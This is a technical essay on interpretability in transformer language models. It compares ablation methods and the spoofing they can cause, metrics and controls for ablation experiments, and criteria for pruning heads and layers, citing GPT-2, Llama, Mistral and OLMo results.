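*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output can make a model worse. In deletion, later layers lose information about the input that they would have used. In spoofing, the replacement gives them misleading information, so the model may treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

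A classifier might have two possible inputs and depend entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappeared, the model should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's output from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of one and the loss is infinite. The component carries the same information in both cases, so the difference in loss comes from the replacement.

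There is some evidence of spoofing in real models. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where the model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Some late heads, called name movers, normally put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When the researchers added random noise to the embedding of the repeated name, these heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. When they instead replaced the repeated name with the other name, the attention pattern stayed the same except that the names switched roles. The noise also made one early head appear to hurt performance, although earlier work had found that it helps.

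### Why optimal ablation gives the smallest gap

Li and Janson want to measure the effect of deletion with as little spoofing as possible. They write the damage as a loss gap:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M(X, A),\, M(X))\big]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the full model's output on a random input $X$, $M(X, A)$ is its output with the component set to the replacement $A$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The gap is zero if the ablation leaves every prediction unchanged.

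Their proof that optimal ablation gives the smallest gap is short. Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss when the replacement is a fixed vector $a$. If $A$ is random but independent of the input, the gap is the average of $g$ over the possible values of $A$. An average can't be lower than the smallest value it includes, so

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \ge \min_a g(a) = \Delta_{\mathrm{opt}}$$

This covers zero, mean and resample ablation. It doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because there the replacement depends on the input.

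The optimal constant gives later layers no more information about the individual input than the other replacements do, so Li and Janson attribute the whole excess, $\Delta - \Delta_{\mathrm{opt}}$, to spoofing. They acknowledge that some spoofing can remain in $\Delta_{\mathrm{opt}}$, because a component that always conveys strong and exact information may have no neutral value.

No exact formula gives $a^*$ in general. If the rest of the model were linear in the component's output and the loss were squared distance, the mean would be optimal. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), an interpretability benchmark, uses the same approach with up to 1,000 training steps and stops early if the loss on separate validation prompts has not improved for 150 steps. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives an approximate constant for single units directly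 from gradients and curvature. Gradient descent may stop short of the best constant, so the measured gap can be larger than the true minimum. If the constant is fitted to too few prompts, the gap measured on those prompts can be too small, which separate validation prompts help to reveal.

For attention heads, Li and Janson make the replacement before the output matrix. Otherwise the optimization could choose a constant in a direction the head cannot write to.

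### How much the replacement changes the result

Li and Janson compared the ablations on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They removed each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs, one at a time. Their counterfactual prompts had the same wording as the originals but different random names.

| Ablation | Mean gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
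|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing the zeros with a better constant removes almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation. Using that constant instead of the mean removes two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation. Zero ablation also ranks the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, while optimal ablation comes closest to the counterfactual ranking.

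Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the earlier measures because an edited prompt that keeps most of the tokens is unlikely to confuse the model. It is still imperfect. The counterfactual and optimal gaps are close for the median component, but the mean counterfactual gap is more than eight times the mean optimal gap, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference. One possible explanation is that counterfactual ablation spoofs the model by making a head that normally carries the right name supply a wrong one.

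The choice between zero and mean ablation may matter less for the heads with the largest effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for the GSM8K mathematics questions. Zero ablation of these heads reduced performance on GSM8K by 40.6%, and mean ablation reduced it by 36.3%. On arithmetic the reductions were 60.2% and 55.4%. These results are compatible with the low rank correlation in GPT-2 small, because two methods can agree that a few heads matter a great deal and still rank the many weaker components differently. Components with small contributions may often be among the weaker ones.

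A low optimal gap on a narrow task can also understate a component's general importance. Every prompt in Li and Janson's test calls for a name, so a single constant can signal to later layers that a name comes next, without carrying information about the particular prompt. If a component normally supplies that signal, optimal ablation leaves it in place. The gap then measures only how much the model depends on the component's output varying between these prompts. On ordinary text, where the next word is usually not a name, the same component could have a much larger effect.

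Li and Janson also compared circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that suffice for a task. Researchers had earlier worked out a circuit for this task by hand. With optimal ablation of everything outside the circuit, the best circuit of the same size that an algorithm found had a gap 29% lower than the manual circuit's. With the other ablations, the algorithm found circuits that were smaller than the manual one and had gaps 84–85% lower. If the manual circuit does contain the important parts, its relatively large gap under the other ablations suggests that the replacements themselves did damage. But the optimal constants might also activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for this task, though Li and Janson consider this unlikely for complex tasks.

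### Choosing the inputs

An ablation requires one set of inputs to test the model and often another to calculate the replacement. Li and Janson average over 20,000 prompts from the task, separately at each token position. The study of looped models uses natural text to measure the loss on individual tokens, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses edited prompts for its mean ablations. A mean over task prompts preserves whatever the component writes on all of them, as does an optimal constant fitted to the task. A mean over natural text preserves less of it, so ablating a component that recognizes the type of task is more likely to have an effect.

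Even a mean can contain information about an individual prompt. Li and Janson's prompts differed in length, and only one reached the last position, so the mean there would have been that prompt's own value. To avoid this, they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. In their zero ablations, they left the start marker unchanged because its vector is the same for every prompt.

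In counterfactual ablation, the edit to the prompt determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* uses the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Replacing Mary with Alice helps locate where the model represents the names. Changing the second John to Mary reverses who gives and who receives, so it affects components that track the recipient. Neither edit affects a component that only detects that the next word should be a name. Zhang and Nanda found that editing the repeated name missed most of the three name movers, but almost all their techniques found all three when they edited the two names at the start of the prompt.

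Edited prompts also need to line up token by token. As Li and Janson point out, adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later token by one position. The replacement for "city" then comes from "a", which can disrupt the model's output for reasons unrelated to negation. Random resampling has the same problem when the prompts differ in sentence structure.

A researcher can also run the experiment in reverse, starting from an edited prompt and restoring one component's output to what it was on the original prompt. This tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the behavior back, whereas ablation tests whether the model needs it. If an answer depends on two components together, removing either does damage, but restoring only one may not help. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because later components can make up for part of its removal (self-repair).

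### Choosing the metric

Accuracy is easy to understand but often too coarse to measure the damage from an ablation. Huang found that GPT-2 small had 0.0% accuracy on simple addition, so no ablation could reduce it. Its accuracy on the copying task was 99.5%, but removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its top guess. The log-probability of the right answer can still fall in both cases. Its mean was −0.83 on copying and −7.44 on addition.

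Probability also cannot fall below zero, so it can miss components that work against the answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the edited prompts reduced the probability of the original answer to an average of 0.03. Restoring a component could then lower that average by at most 0.03, and the detection threshold was a fall of about 0.027. One of the two heads known to work against the correct name lowered the probability by 0.022, too little to be detected. Measuring the logit difference between the two names detected both heads.

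Logit difference can rise either because the right answer's logit goes up or because the wrong answer's goes down. On an edited prompt, where the model scores the wrong name higher, general damage to the model can lower that score and look like a recovery. *How to use and interpret activation patching* therefore recommends checking the individual answers and calculating several metrics, which takes little compute compared with running the model. Log-probability doesn't require choosing a wrong answer, but it hardly rises once the right answer's probability is close to 1.

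Researchers also have to choose whether to compare the ablated model with the correct answers or with its own original predictions. Removing a component that makes predictions worse lowers the loss against the correct answers, but counts as damage when measured by KL divergence from the original predictions. Li and Janson prefer KL divergence because they want to explain what the model does, including its mistakes. It also needs fewer samples, since the original model gives a probability for every possible next token, while the text contains only one next token at each position. An engineer who cares only about performance may reasonably prefer to use the correct answers.

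### Choosing the controls

Any removal may disturb a model a little, and the largest of 144 effects will look impressive even if much of it is chance. To guard against this, Huang split 200 copying examples into two halves, using the first to select the five heads with the largest effects and the second to measure those heads' effects. The rankings of all 144 heads were almost identical across the two halves (rank correlation 0.974), and removing one of the five reduced the log-probability on the second half by 0.412 on average.

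Huang then compared this figure with the effects of removing 1,000 random sets of five heads. Their average effect was 0.029, and 95% of the sets were at or below 0.113. Because four of the selected heads were in the first two layers, where removing any head might do unusual damage, Huang also tested 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads from each layer but excluded the selected ones. Their average effect was 0.051. No set in either group reached 0.412.

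This is convincing evidence that the selected heads have larger effects than other heads under zero ablation. However, the ranking was so stable that its top five were to be expected to beat random sets. Huang also calculated each set's value by averaging the effects of removing its heads one at a time, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when all five are removed together. Since Huang did not try mean or resample ablation, some of the 0.412 may be due to spoofing.

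Huang's test did not show that the five heads were specialized for copying. If they were, removing them should harm addition less than copying. The effect on copying was larger by 0.139, but 78 in every 1,000 random sets would be expected to show at least as large a difference (p = 0.078). In a repeat with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed in advance to reporting, the difference fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The original figures imply that removing the heads also reduced the log-probability of correct sums by about 0.27, two-thirds of the effect on copying. A head can thus have a strong and reproducible effect on a task without being specialized for it. DistilGPT2 did show a clear difference of 0.492 (p = 0.001), so the negative result doesn't hold for every model. Addition is also a weak comparison task, because GPT-2 small never got it right even before the heads were removed.

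The rule for drawing random controls affects how strict the comparison is. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* excludes from its random controls the 20 components that ranked highest by another measure. Such controls show whether the chosen components matter more than ordinary ones, but they are a weaker test of whether the ranking found the most important ones. In the Llama-3.1-8B study, removing five random heads reduced performance on GSM8K by about 6%, with a standard deviation almost as large. Removing the selected heads reduced it by 40.6%, far outside that range. A reduction of 5% or 10% would be hard to distinguish from the effect of removing random heads.

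### What an ablation report should state

For others to check an ablation result, the report should give:

- the component and token positions, and whether the researcher removed it alone or together with others;
- the exact point of replacement, especially whether it comes before or after the output matrix, and a test that the code changes only the intended component;
- the replacement value, the inputs used to calculate it, and the treatment of the first token;
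- the test inputs, their number, and whether the same inputs served to select the component;
- the metric's value before ablation as well as the change, with a measure of uncertainty;
- the rule for drawing controls, the number of draws, and the effect on at least one other task.

A report of an ablation experiment should also include the effect of every component tested, because the strongest few aren't enough to judge whether the ranking is stable or how large a typical effect is. Huang saved the effect of every head, along with the random seeds and software versions. The main experiment takes less than four minutes on an ordinary CPU, and a complete rerun reproduced the saved results exactly, apart from the timestamp.

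## Whether small contributions predict harmless removal

One can test whether size predicts importance by ranking components by the size of their contributions and comparing that with a ranking by the damage from removing them. The two rankings agree fairly well for attention heads when each input is considered separately. They agree less for whole layers, and the result depends on the model and on how size and damage are measured.

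### Attention heads with short outputs

The most favorable evidence comes from *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, which looked for heads that a model can do without on a given input. It gave each head six scores. The first two are the average attention weight on the first token and the average entropy of the attention weights, which is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens. The next two are the norm of the first token's value vector and the average norm of all tokens' value vectors, whose attention-weighted sum is the head's output. The last two are the norm of that output at the last token and its average norm. Dividing each score by its average over the heads in the same layer gave six more.

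The researchers tested 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For each question, they zeroed every head whose score passed a threshold. They varied the threshold to remove up to about 30% of the heads and recorded how accuracy changed.

The average output norm, relative to the layer, was the best score in 8 of the 14 models and among the best three in 13. The researchers used the best score for each model, leaving out the weight on the first token because earlier work had used it. On average, they could zero 12.2% of the heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The share ranged from 5.8% to 20.6%. When they used the weight on the first token instead, the average was only 4.6%. The share was higher on two other multiple-choice benchmarks: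 21.4% on PIQA, which tests physical common sense, and 14.5% on WinoGrande, which tests the ability to tell what a pronoun refers to.

This is a fairly demanding test, because the researchers removed all the selected heads at once and replaced their outputs with zeros, which usually does more damage than using a well-chosen constant. Some of the heads they could remove from the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model must also have had outputs almost half as long as the layer's average. The threshold that selected 15% of that model's heads on MMLU was 46% of the layer's average norm, and the researchers could zero 19.5% of the heads.

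The 12.2% figure is somewhat optimistic because the same MMLU questions were used to choose the best score for each model and to measure accuracy. Someone who chose one score in advance would probably remove fewer heads. Output norm also had a less consistent advantage on PIQA, where its raw or relative form was the best score for 6 of the 14 models.

Another possible weakness is that the researchers measured each head's output before applying the output matrix, where its norm depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Measuring the norm after applying the matrix made little difference in the three trained models they checked. The average share of removable heads was 8.3%, compared with 8.6% before, and the share changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points in any model.

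A more serious limit is that the researchers chose which heads to zero separately for each input. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and they could zero an average of 17.1% of them, or about 175, per question. This average doesn't show whether the heads were the same every time, in which case an engineer could delete them, or changed from question to question, in which case every head in the model might be necessary for some question.

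Some evidence suggests that the set of inactive heads changes with the input. When the researchers gave an OLMo 2 model longer and longer stretches of three texts, heads switched between active and inactive. The percentage of inactive heads in each layer was similar across MMLU, PIQA and WinoGrande, but different heads could make up the same percentage. The study therefore supports the inference that a head whose output has a small norm on an input can be removed harmlessly for that input, but it doesn't support deleting the head's parameters. The method doesn't save computation either, because one has to compute a head's output to find its norm.

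### Deleting layers that barely turn the stream

Pruning removes a component for every input, so it tests a stronger claim. *ShortGPT* used the cosine-similarity score to choose which layers to delete. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov et al., 2025) used similarity to choose a run of consecutive layers. Csordás and colleagues report that Gromov and colleagues could remove half of a network's layers without significantly affecting its MMLU results, though its performance on mathematics suffered. This supports the inference that layers that make small changes can be removed harmlessly.

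Pruning did not succeed on every multiple-choice task. According to Hinostroza and colleagues, in the experiments on LLaMA-2-70B, accuracy on MMLU held up through the early stages of pruning, but accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, fell immediately. Gromov and colleagues concluded that deeper layers are essential for reasoning and less relevant to recalling facts.

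That conclusion assumes that cosine similarity had identified the layers whose removal would harm each task least. Hinostroza and colleagues tested this assumption by repeating the experiment on LLaMA-3-8B with a different ranking. At each step, they measured how removing each remaining layer affected accuracy on the task's training set, then removed the one whose removal did the least harm. Without 22% of its layers, the model still had more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag, compared with 79% for the full model. With the cosine ranking, accuracy dropped much sooner. Part of the difference came from removing layers one at a time instead of in a consecutive run, but the cosine ranking still did worse when they applied it one layer at a time.

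So a good number of layers were unnecessary for HellaSwag, and cosine-based pruning had removed the wrong ones. A bad pruning result can mean that a model needs nearly all its layers or only that the criterion is poor, and cosine-based pruning alone can't show which.

### How well the cosine score predicts lost accuracy

Hinostroza and colleagues also compared the two rankings directly. They removed single layers from Mistral, Pythia and OLMo and measured accuracy on ten datasets. Six were question-answering benchmarks, one was the web-text collection C4, and three were sets of instructions with answers, including one for mathematics and one for programming. They left out the first two and last two layers of each model because these were plainly important and behaved as outliers. That left 28 layers per model, or 840 cases across the three models and ten datasets.

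Higher cosine scores went with larger losses of accuracy, but the correlation was only −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo (negative because the researchers recorded a loss as a negative change). A linear prediction from the score would therefore account for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in accuracy loss. Including the outer layers would probably have strengthened the correlations, but nobody proposes to delete those layers, so the score is useful only if it can distinguish among the middle ones.

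The researchers then ranked the 28 layers by each measure and found that the cosine score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. A random order would be wrong in 96.4% of cases, since each layer has a 1 in 28 chance of getting the correct rank. But counting every wrong rank exaggerates the problem, because an order that only swapped neighboring layers would be excellent and still get every rank wrong. The researchers also found that the rank was substantially wrong in 53.6% of cases, which is more informative. They don't give the corresponding figure for a random order, which would show how much better than chance the score is.

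Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements. If a model answers 60% of 500 questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is about 2 percentage points, so layers whose removal lowers accuracy by similar amounts can easily swap ranks. The cosine score was also averaged over every token in long sequences, whereas accuracy on C4 and the instruction sets depended only on the last token of each text. A layer that matters mainly at that last token would have little effect on the average cosine.

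These problems can't explain the result for layer 16 of OLMo. Its cosine score was very low, yet removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the model without this layer did no better than guessing. In a separate experiment, layers 17 to 31 of Pythia looked nearly irrelevant by cosine on every dataset, but removing some of them did significant harm. Hinostroza and colleagues also prove that a layer can have an arbitrarily low score in a model whose accuracy depends entirely on it.

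The correlations were weak partly because the damage from removing a layer varied with the task much more than the cosine score did. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on the mathematics instructions and by about 1% on the programming ones. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on the mathematics set and lowered it by about 6% on the programming set. The cosine scores were almost the same for every dataset, so they gave nearly the same ranking of layers each time and couldn't match rankings by damage that differed between tasks, even if the scores were measured more precisely.

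### Ranking layers by accuracy instead

As a replacement, Hinostroza and colleagues propose measuring the accuracy that a model loses when one removes a layer. If $A$ is the full model's accuracy, $A_{-l}$ its accuracy without layer $l$, and $r$ the accuracy of random guessing, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\max(A_{-l} - r,\ 0)}{\max(A - r,\ 0)}$$

The score is 0 if removing the layer makes no difference, 1 if it reduces accuracy to chance, and negative if it improves accuracy.

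They tested the score by pruning a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B and averaging its accuracy over eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The unpruned model averaged 70.0%. The table shows how the choice of calibration data, the texts used to rank the layers, affected the pruned models:

| Ranking criterion | Each benchmark's own training data | A mixture from all eight | C4 web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after removal | 67.5% | 65.0% | 50.2% |
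| Cosine-similarity score | 59.5% | 60.1% | 59.7% |
| Change in output distribution after removal | 57.4% | 55.4% | 57.6% |
| Perplexity after removal | 54.9% | 47.1% | 52.7% |

With training data from the benchmark being tested, measured accuracy was clearly the best criterion. On two benchmarks, the pruned model did slightly better than the original. The criterion and the final test measured the same thing on the same kind of question, which makes these results less surprising.

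The last two rows are more surprising. Both criteria test the effect of removing a layer, but both did worse in every column than the cosine score, which involves no removal. Measuring damage is therefore not automatically better than measuring size. A removal test that uses one metric can be a poor guide to damage on another.

The accuracy-based score also depends heavily on the calibration data. With C4, it came last of the seven criteria in the comparison. The researchers used 1,500 texts and scored only the last token of each, so the ranking depended on 1,500 predictions of web text, which have little to do with answering questions. When they calibrated on the training data from a single benchmark and tested on all eight, the average ranged from 56.3% to 63.2%. No other benchmark was a good substitute for MMLU or BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The cosine score stayed near 60% whatever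 the calibration data. An engineer who doesn't know what a model will be used for may reasonably prefer the cosine score, though it is the weaker measure when the task is known.

The formula also can't rank the most important layers among themselves. Suppose that the full model has 65% accuracy and guessing gives 25%. Removing one layer might reduce accuracy to 25%, while removing another might make the model choose wrong answers systematically, for an accuracy of 10%. Both layers score 1. This hardly matters for pruning, because one would keep both. The score also becomes unreliable when the full model is only a little better than guessing. A change of one percentage point in $A_{-l}$ changes the score by 0.025 when $A$ is 65% and by 0.2 when $A$ is 30%. Finally, a layer scores 0 if removing it makes the model less confident without changing its answers.

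The method also requires a lot of computation. It needs a separate run for each layer, and it works best when all the measurements are repeated after each deletion. When the researchers pruned Mistral for the mathematics instructions, accuracy ended at 22% if they chose every layer from the initial scores and 44% if they measured again after each deletion. They estimate that pruning half of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model this way would take between 1.1 and 8.5 days on two NVIDIA H100 processors, depending on the dataset. That is practical for a one-time decision but slow for exploring a model.

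Engineers often fine-tune a model after pruning it, which is called healing, and this greatly reduces the difference between the criteria for choosing what to remove. After Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B and fine-tuned it separately on each benchmark, the average accuracy was 73.2% with their criterion, 72.6% with cosine and 62.7% with random deletion. The choice of criterion mattered more when they removed half the model. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, their criterion scored 42.2, cosine 31.2 and random deletion 20.5.

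Based on these figures, cosine pruning seems quite safe for an engineer who can fine-tune the pruned model, at least when removing up to a quarter of the layers. But the figures provide little evidence about whether the deleted layers were important in the original model, because fine-tuning changes the remaining weights. A good result afterward shows that the smaller model could relearn the task, perhaps in a different way.

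### Ranking layers by what happens to errors

Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, tried a criterion that measures neither the size of a contribution nor the damage from removal. They run a model twice on the same text, adding a little noise to the embeddings the second time. Let $e_l$ be the difference between the two residual streams at layer $l$. The squared relative error and its growth across the layer are

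$$V_l = \frac{\|e_l\|^2}{\|h_l\|^2}, \qquad \rho_l = \frac{V_{l+1}}{V_l}$$

The error shrinks relative to the stream if $\rho$ is below 1 and grows if $\rho$ is above 1. A layer that adds nothing leaves both the error and the stream unchanged, so its $\rho$ is exactly 1. Basu and colleagues therefore treat the layers with $\rho$ closest to 1 as the best candidates for removal. Their method needs only two runs of the model to get $\rho$ for every layer.

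They acknowledge that the reasoning doesn't work in reverse. A layer that rotated every stream vector by 90 degrees would rotate the error in the same way and leave both lengths unchanged, so its $\rho$ would be 1 even though it had changed the stream completely. A constant contribution can cause the opposite mistake, making a layer look important even though a fixed vector could replace it. For example, adding a constant vector of length 4 to a perpendicular stream vector of length 3 gives a vector of length 5 and doesn't change the error, so $\rho$ is $(3/5)^2 = 0.36$.

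Basu and colleagues removed 31 of LLaMA-2-7B's 32 layers, one at a time. The full model had a perplexity of 5.47 on text from Wikipedia, and for 21 of the 31 layers, removal raised perplexity by less than 0.5. Removing layer 12, which had a $\rho$ of 1.043, did the least damage, raising perplexity by 0.22. Removing layer 0, which had a $\rho$ of 9.41, was catastrophic. Across the layers, the rank correlation between the distance of $\rho$ from 1 and the increase in perplexity was 0.46.

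Most layers of this model are thus fairly harmless to remove singly. Choosing several to remove together is harder, as these perplexities show:

| Layers removed | $\rho$ closest to 1 | Lowest cosine-similarity score | Last layers first | Best set found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.13 | 6.30 | 6.99 | 6.02 |
| 4 | 7.92 | 8.45 | 9.96 | 7.01 |
| 6 | 10.67 | 15.47 | 15.47 | 8.75 |
| 8 | 14.62 | 23.75 | 25.41 | 11.61 |

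With eight layers removed, the cosine score did little better than the crude rule of deleting from the end. This fits with the late layers it selected, 21 and 23 to 29, which are the same eight that *ShortGPT* had published. The $\rho$ criterion selected layers 7, 9 to 14 and 30. Both criteria aim to find layers that do almost nothing, but the two sets had no layer in common, so at least one criterion must be measuring something else.

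In the table, removing the four layers chosen by $\rho$ gave better perplexity than removing the four chosen by cosine, but it gave lower accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The model averaged 65.1% without the layers chosen by $\rho$ and 68.2% without those chosen by cosine, compared with 72.3% for the full model. This reversal is somewhat uncertain because Basu and colleagues used only 300 questions per benchmark, or 1,200 in total, which gives each average a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

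Deleting eight layers based on both criteria, weighted equally, gave a perplexity of 14.2, compared with 16.2 for $\rho$ alone and 25.3 for cosine alone in the same run. Accuracy was 60.0%, almost the same as the 59.9% for cosine alone. The lower perplexity suggests that each criterion contains information that the other lacks.

### The reversal on Mistral-7B

The results for LLaMA-2-7B didn't hold for Mistral-7B, where the distance of $\rho$ from 1 had a rank correlation of only 0.12 with the damage from removing a layer, which could easily be chance. The layer's relative norm had a correlation of 0.48 (p = 0.006), so layers with small contributions tended to be safer to remove in this model. Basu and colleagues report the correlation for relative norm only for Mistral-7B, so their results don't show whether relative norm also predicts the damage in LLaMA-2-7B.

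A correlation of 0.48 makes relative norm a useful guide to which layers to examine, but ranking layers by it would still misplace many of them. The estimate is also imprecise, because with about 31 layers the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.15 to 0.7. The interval for the correlation of 0.12 is about −0.25 to 0.45. These intervals overlap considerably, so the data are too few to establish that relative norm is the better predictor, even for this one model.

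The cosine-similarity score did not significantly predict the damage on either model, though with so few layers a correlation of 0.3 would not be significant either. The result on Mistral-7B is puzzling given the result for relative norm, because the two measures rank small contributions identically when they are at the same angle to the stream. The difference must come from the angles or from the averaging over tokens. Some of Mistral's layers may write partly in the direction of the stream, which would add to the relative norm but hardly affect the cosine.

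In a pruning test on Mistral-7B, however, the cosine score did well. Removing four layers gave a perplexity of 8.2 and an accuracy of 72.1% with the cosine score, compared with 9.0 and 70.5% with $\rho$. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the cosine score's tendency to select layers between 23 and 27, where the model's most removable layers lie. A criterion can evidently rank all the layers poorly and still find a few good ones to delete. Random selection can also find good ones by luck. In three random draws of four layers, perplexity ranged from 8.7 to 134.7, so the best draw beat $\rho$. On Qwen3.5-2B, $\rho$ did better than the cosine score, with a perplexity of 33.4 compared with 46.2.

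### Late layers in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a late layer with small contributions in Llama 3.1 70B barely changed what later layers added, but changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. This suggests why late layers can look dispensable by one measure of damage and necessary by another. The relative norm of the contributions drops suddenly near the middle of the network, and the drop is largest for attention. At about the same depth, the cosine between a contribution and the stream changes from mostly negative to positive, which suggests that the layers switch from erasing features to strengthening them.

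In a variation on the skipping experiment, the researchers separated effects on the current prediction from effects on future ones. They chose a position in the text, skipped a layer only at tokens up to that position, and measured the effects only at later tokens. Skipping a late layer then had almost no effect on the computation at the later tokens, except for a few layers near the top. It also changed the predictions there much less than skipping an early layer did. The paper's abstract refers to a much smaller effect on "output predictions" in general, but this holds only for predictions at later tokens, not for the prediction at the token where the model skips the layer.

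Whether a layer is important can therefore depend on which predictions one counts, even with the same model, texts and kind of ablation. A small contribution predicted a layer's effect on future tokens well but its effect on the current token poorly.

The claim that late layers matter as much as early ones for the current prediction depends partly on the metric. Csordás and colleagues measured the length of the difference between the output probability vectors with and without the layer, which can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$. If two candidates for a token are nearly tied, a slight change can move half of the total probability from one to the other and produce a value of 0.71. Because they reported only the largest value, an early layer whose removal ruins almost every prediction could score about the same as a late layer whose removal changes only a few close predictions.

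They also examined how the prediction develops with depth, using the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and output matrix to the stream at an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. From around the middle of the network, these predictions begin to approach the final one, and the five most likely tokens increasingly match the final five. This supports their view that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the next token.

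If that is right, deleting late layers should do more harm to perplexity, which depends on the exact probability of every token, than to multiple-choice accuracy, which requires only that the right answer remain more probable than the others. LLaMA-2-7B showed this pattern when Basu and colleagues deleted four layers. Deleting the late layers chosen by cosine raised perplexity more, but lowered accuracy less, than deleting the mostly middle layers chosen by $\rho$. The same explanation would also help account for how little MMLU accuracy can fall after heavy pruning. Mistral-7B fits less well, because deleting its late layers did less harm to both perplexity and accuracy.

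Csordás and colleagues found similar patterns in the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and instruction tuning made little difference to the 70-billion one. The Qwen 3 models varied more. In Qwen 3 14B, contributions were fairly steady throughout the network. In Qwen 3 32B, the late layers made larger relative contributions than the early ones, but skipping the late layers still had little effect on predictions at later tokens.

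## How a small contribution can decide the output

Removing layer 16 of OLMo ruined many of the model's answers, although the layer barely changed the direction of the residual stream. Neither a norm nor the cosine-similarity score shows how strongly the rest of the model responds to the direction of a contribution.

### The first-order estimate

Let $c$ be a sublayer's contribution at one token, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream just after the model adds $c$. Each entry of $g$ is the rate at which the loss would rise if the matching entry of the stream rose slightly and all later layers ran again. Removing $c$ changes the loss by approximately

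$$-g \cdot c = -\|g\|\,\|c\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. To remove the contribution at several tokens, one adds up these products. In this approximation the change can't be larger than $\|g\|\,\|c\|$, so a short contribution is harmless if the loss isn't very sensitive to the stream at that point. If one doesn't know $g$, the length of $c$ gives no bound.

The formula also gives a reason to prefer relative norm to absolute norm. The final normalization removes the effect of the stream's length, so doubling the final stream $h$ leaves the output unchanged and halves $g$. The bound equals the relative norm multiplied by $\|g\|\,\|h\|$, a measure of sensitivity that therefore doesn't depend on the stream's scale. Before the last layer, this independence is only approximate, because later sublayers add vectors that don't grow in proportion to the stream.

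In a method called attribution patching, researchers use the same approximation to avoid running a separate ablation for every component. Replacing $c$ with another vector $c'$ changes the loss by about $g \cdot (c' - c)$, and one backward pass gives $g for every component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) estimate the effects of all components on a pair of prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass. Testing small components individually would be impractical, since Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. They therefore make the real replacement first for the components with the largest estimates.

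### Two candidate tokens

Suppose that a model has to choose between two tokens, A and B. The difference between their logits depends on the stream's component along one direction, $d$, and on the number by which the final normalization divides. Before the last sublayer adds its contribution, the stream has a norm of 100 and a component of −0.4 along $d$. Positive values favor A, so the model prefers B. Suppose also that the logit difference is 250 times the component along $d$, divided by the stream's norm. Ignoring all other tokens, two possible contributions have these effects:

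| Contribution | Cosine score | Component along $d$ | Logit of A minus logit of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.4 | −1.00 | 27% |
| Norm 1, along $d$ | 0.00005 | 0.6 | 1.50 | 82% |
| Norm 50, at right angles to the stream and to $d$ | 0.106 | −0.4 | −0.89 | 29% |

Of the two contributions, only the one of norm 1 changes the model's top prediction, although the one of norm 50 has a score about 2,000 times as high. The larger contribution reduces B's lead by about 11% because it lengthens the stream, and the final normalization then divides by a larger number.

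The short contribution could change the choice only because the two tokens were nearly tied. It can move the component along $d$ by at most 1, so it couldn't have changed the choice if the component had been −5. Even in the last layer, a short contribution can change the output only when the top tokens are close, unless the output is much more sensitive than in this example.

The example also depends on the directions of the two contributions. In a stream with 4,096 entries, a randomly oriented vector typically has a component of about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. That is 0.016 for a vector of norm 1 and 0.78 for one of norm 50, and the larger component would overturn B's lead if it had the right sign. Size is therefore a sensible guide to the contributions' effects when their directions are unknown. But training adjusts a sublayer's weights according to their effect on the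 loss, so there is little reason to expect its contributions to point in random directions.

### When the estimate fails

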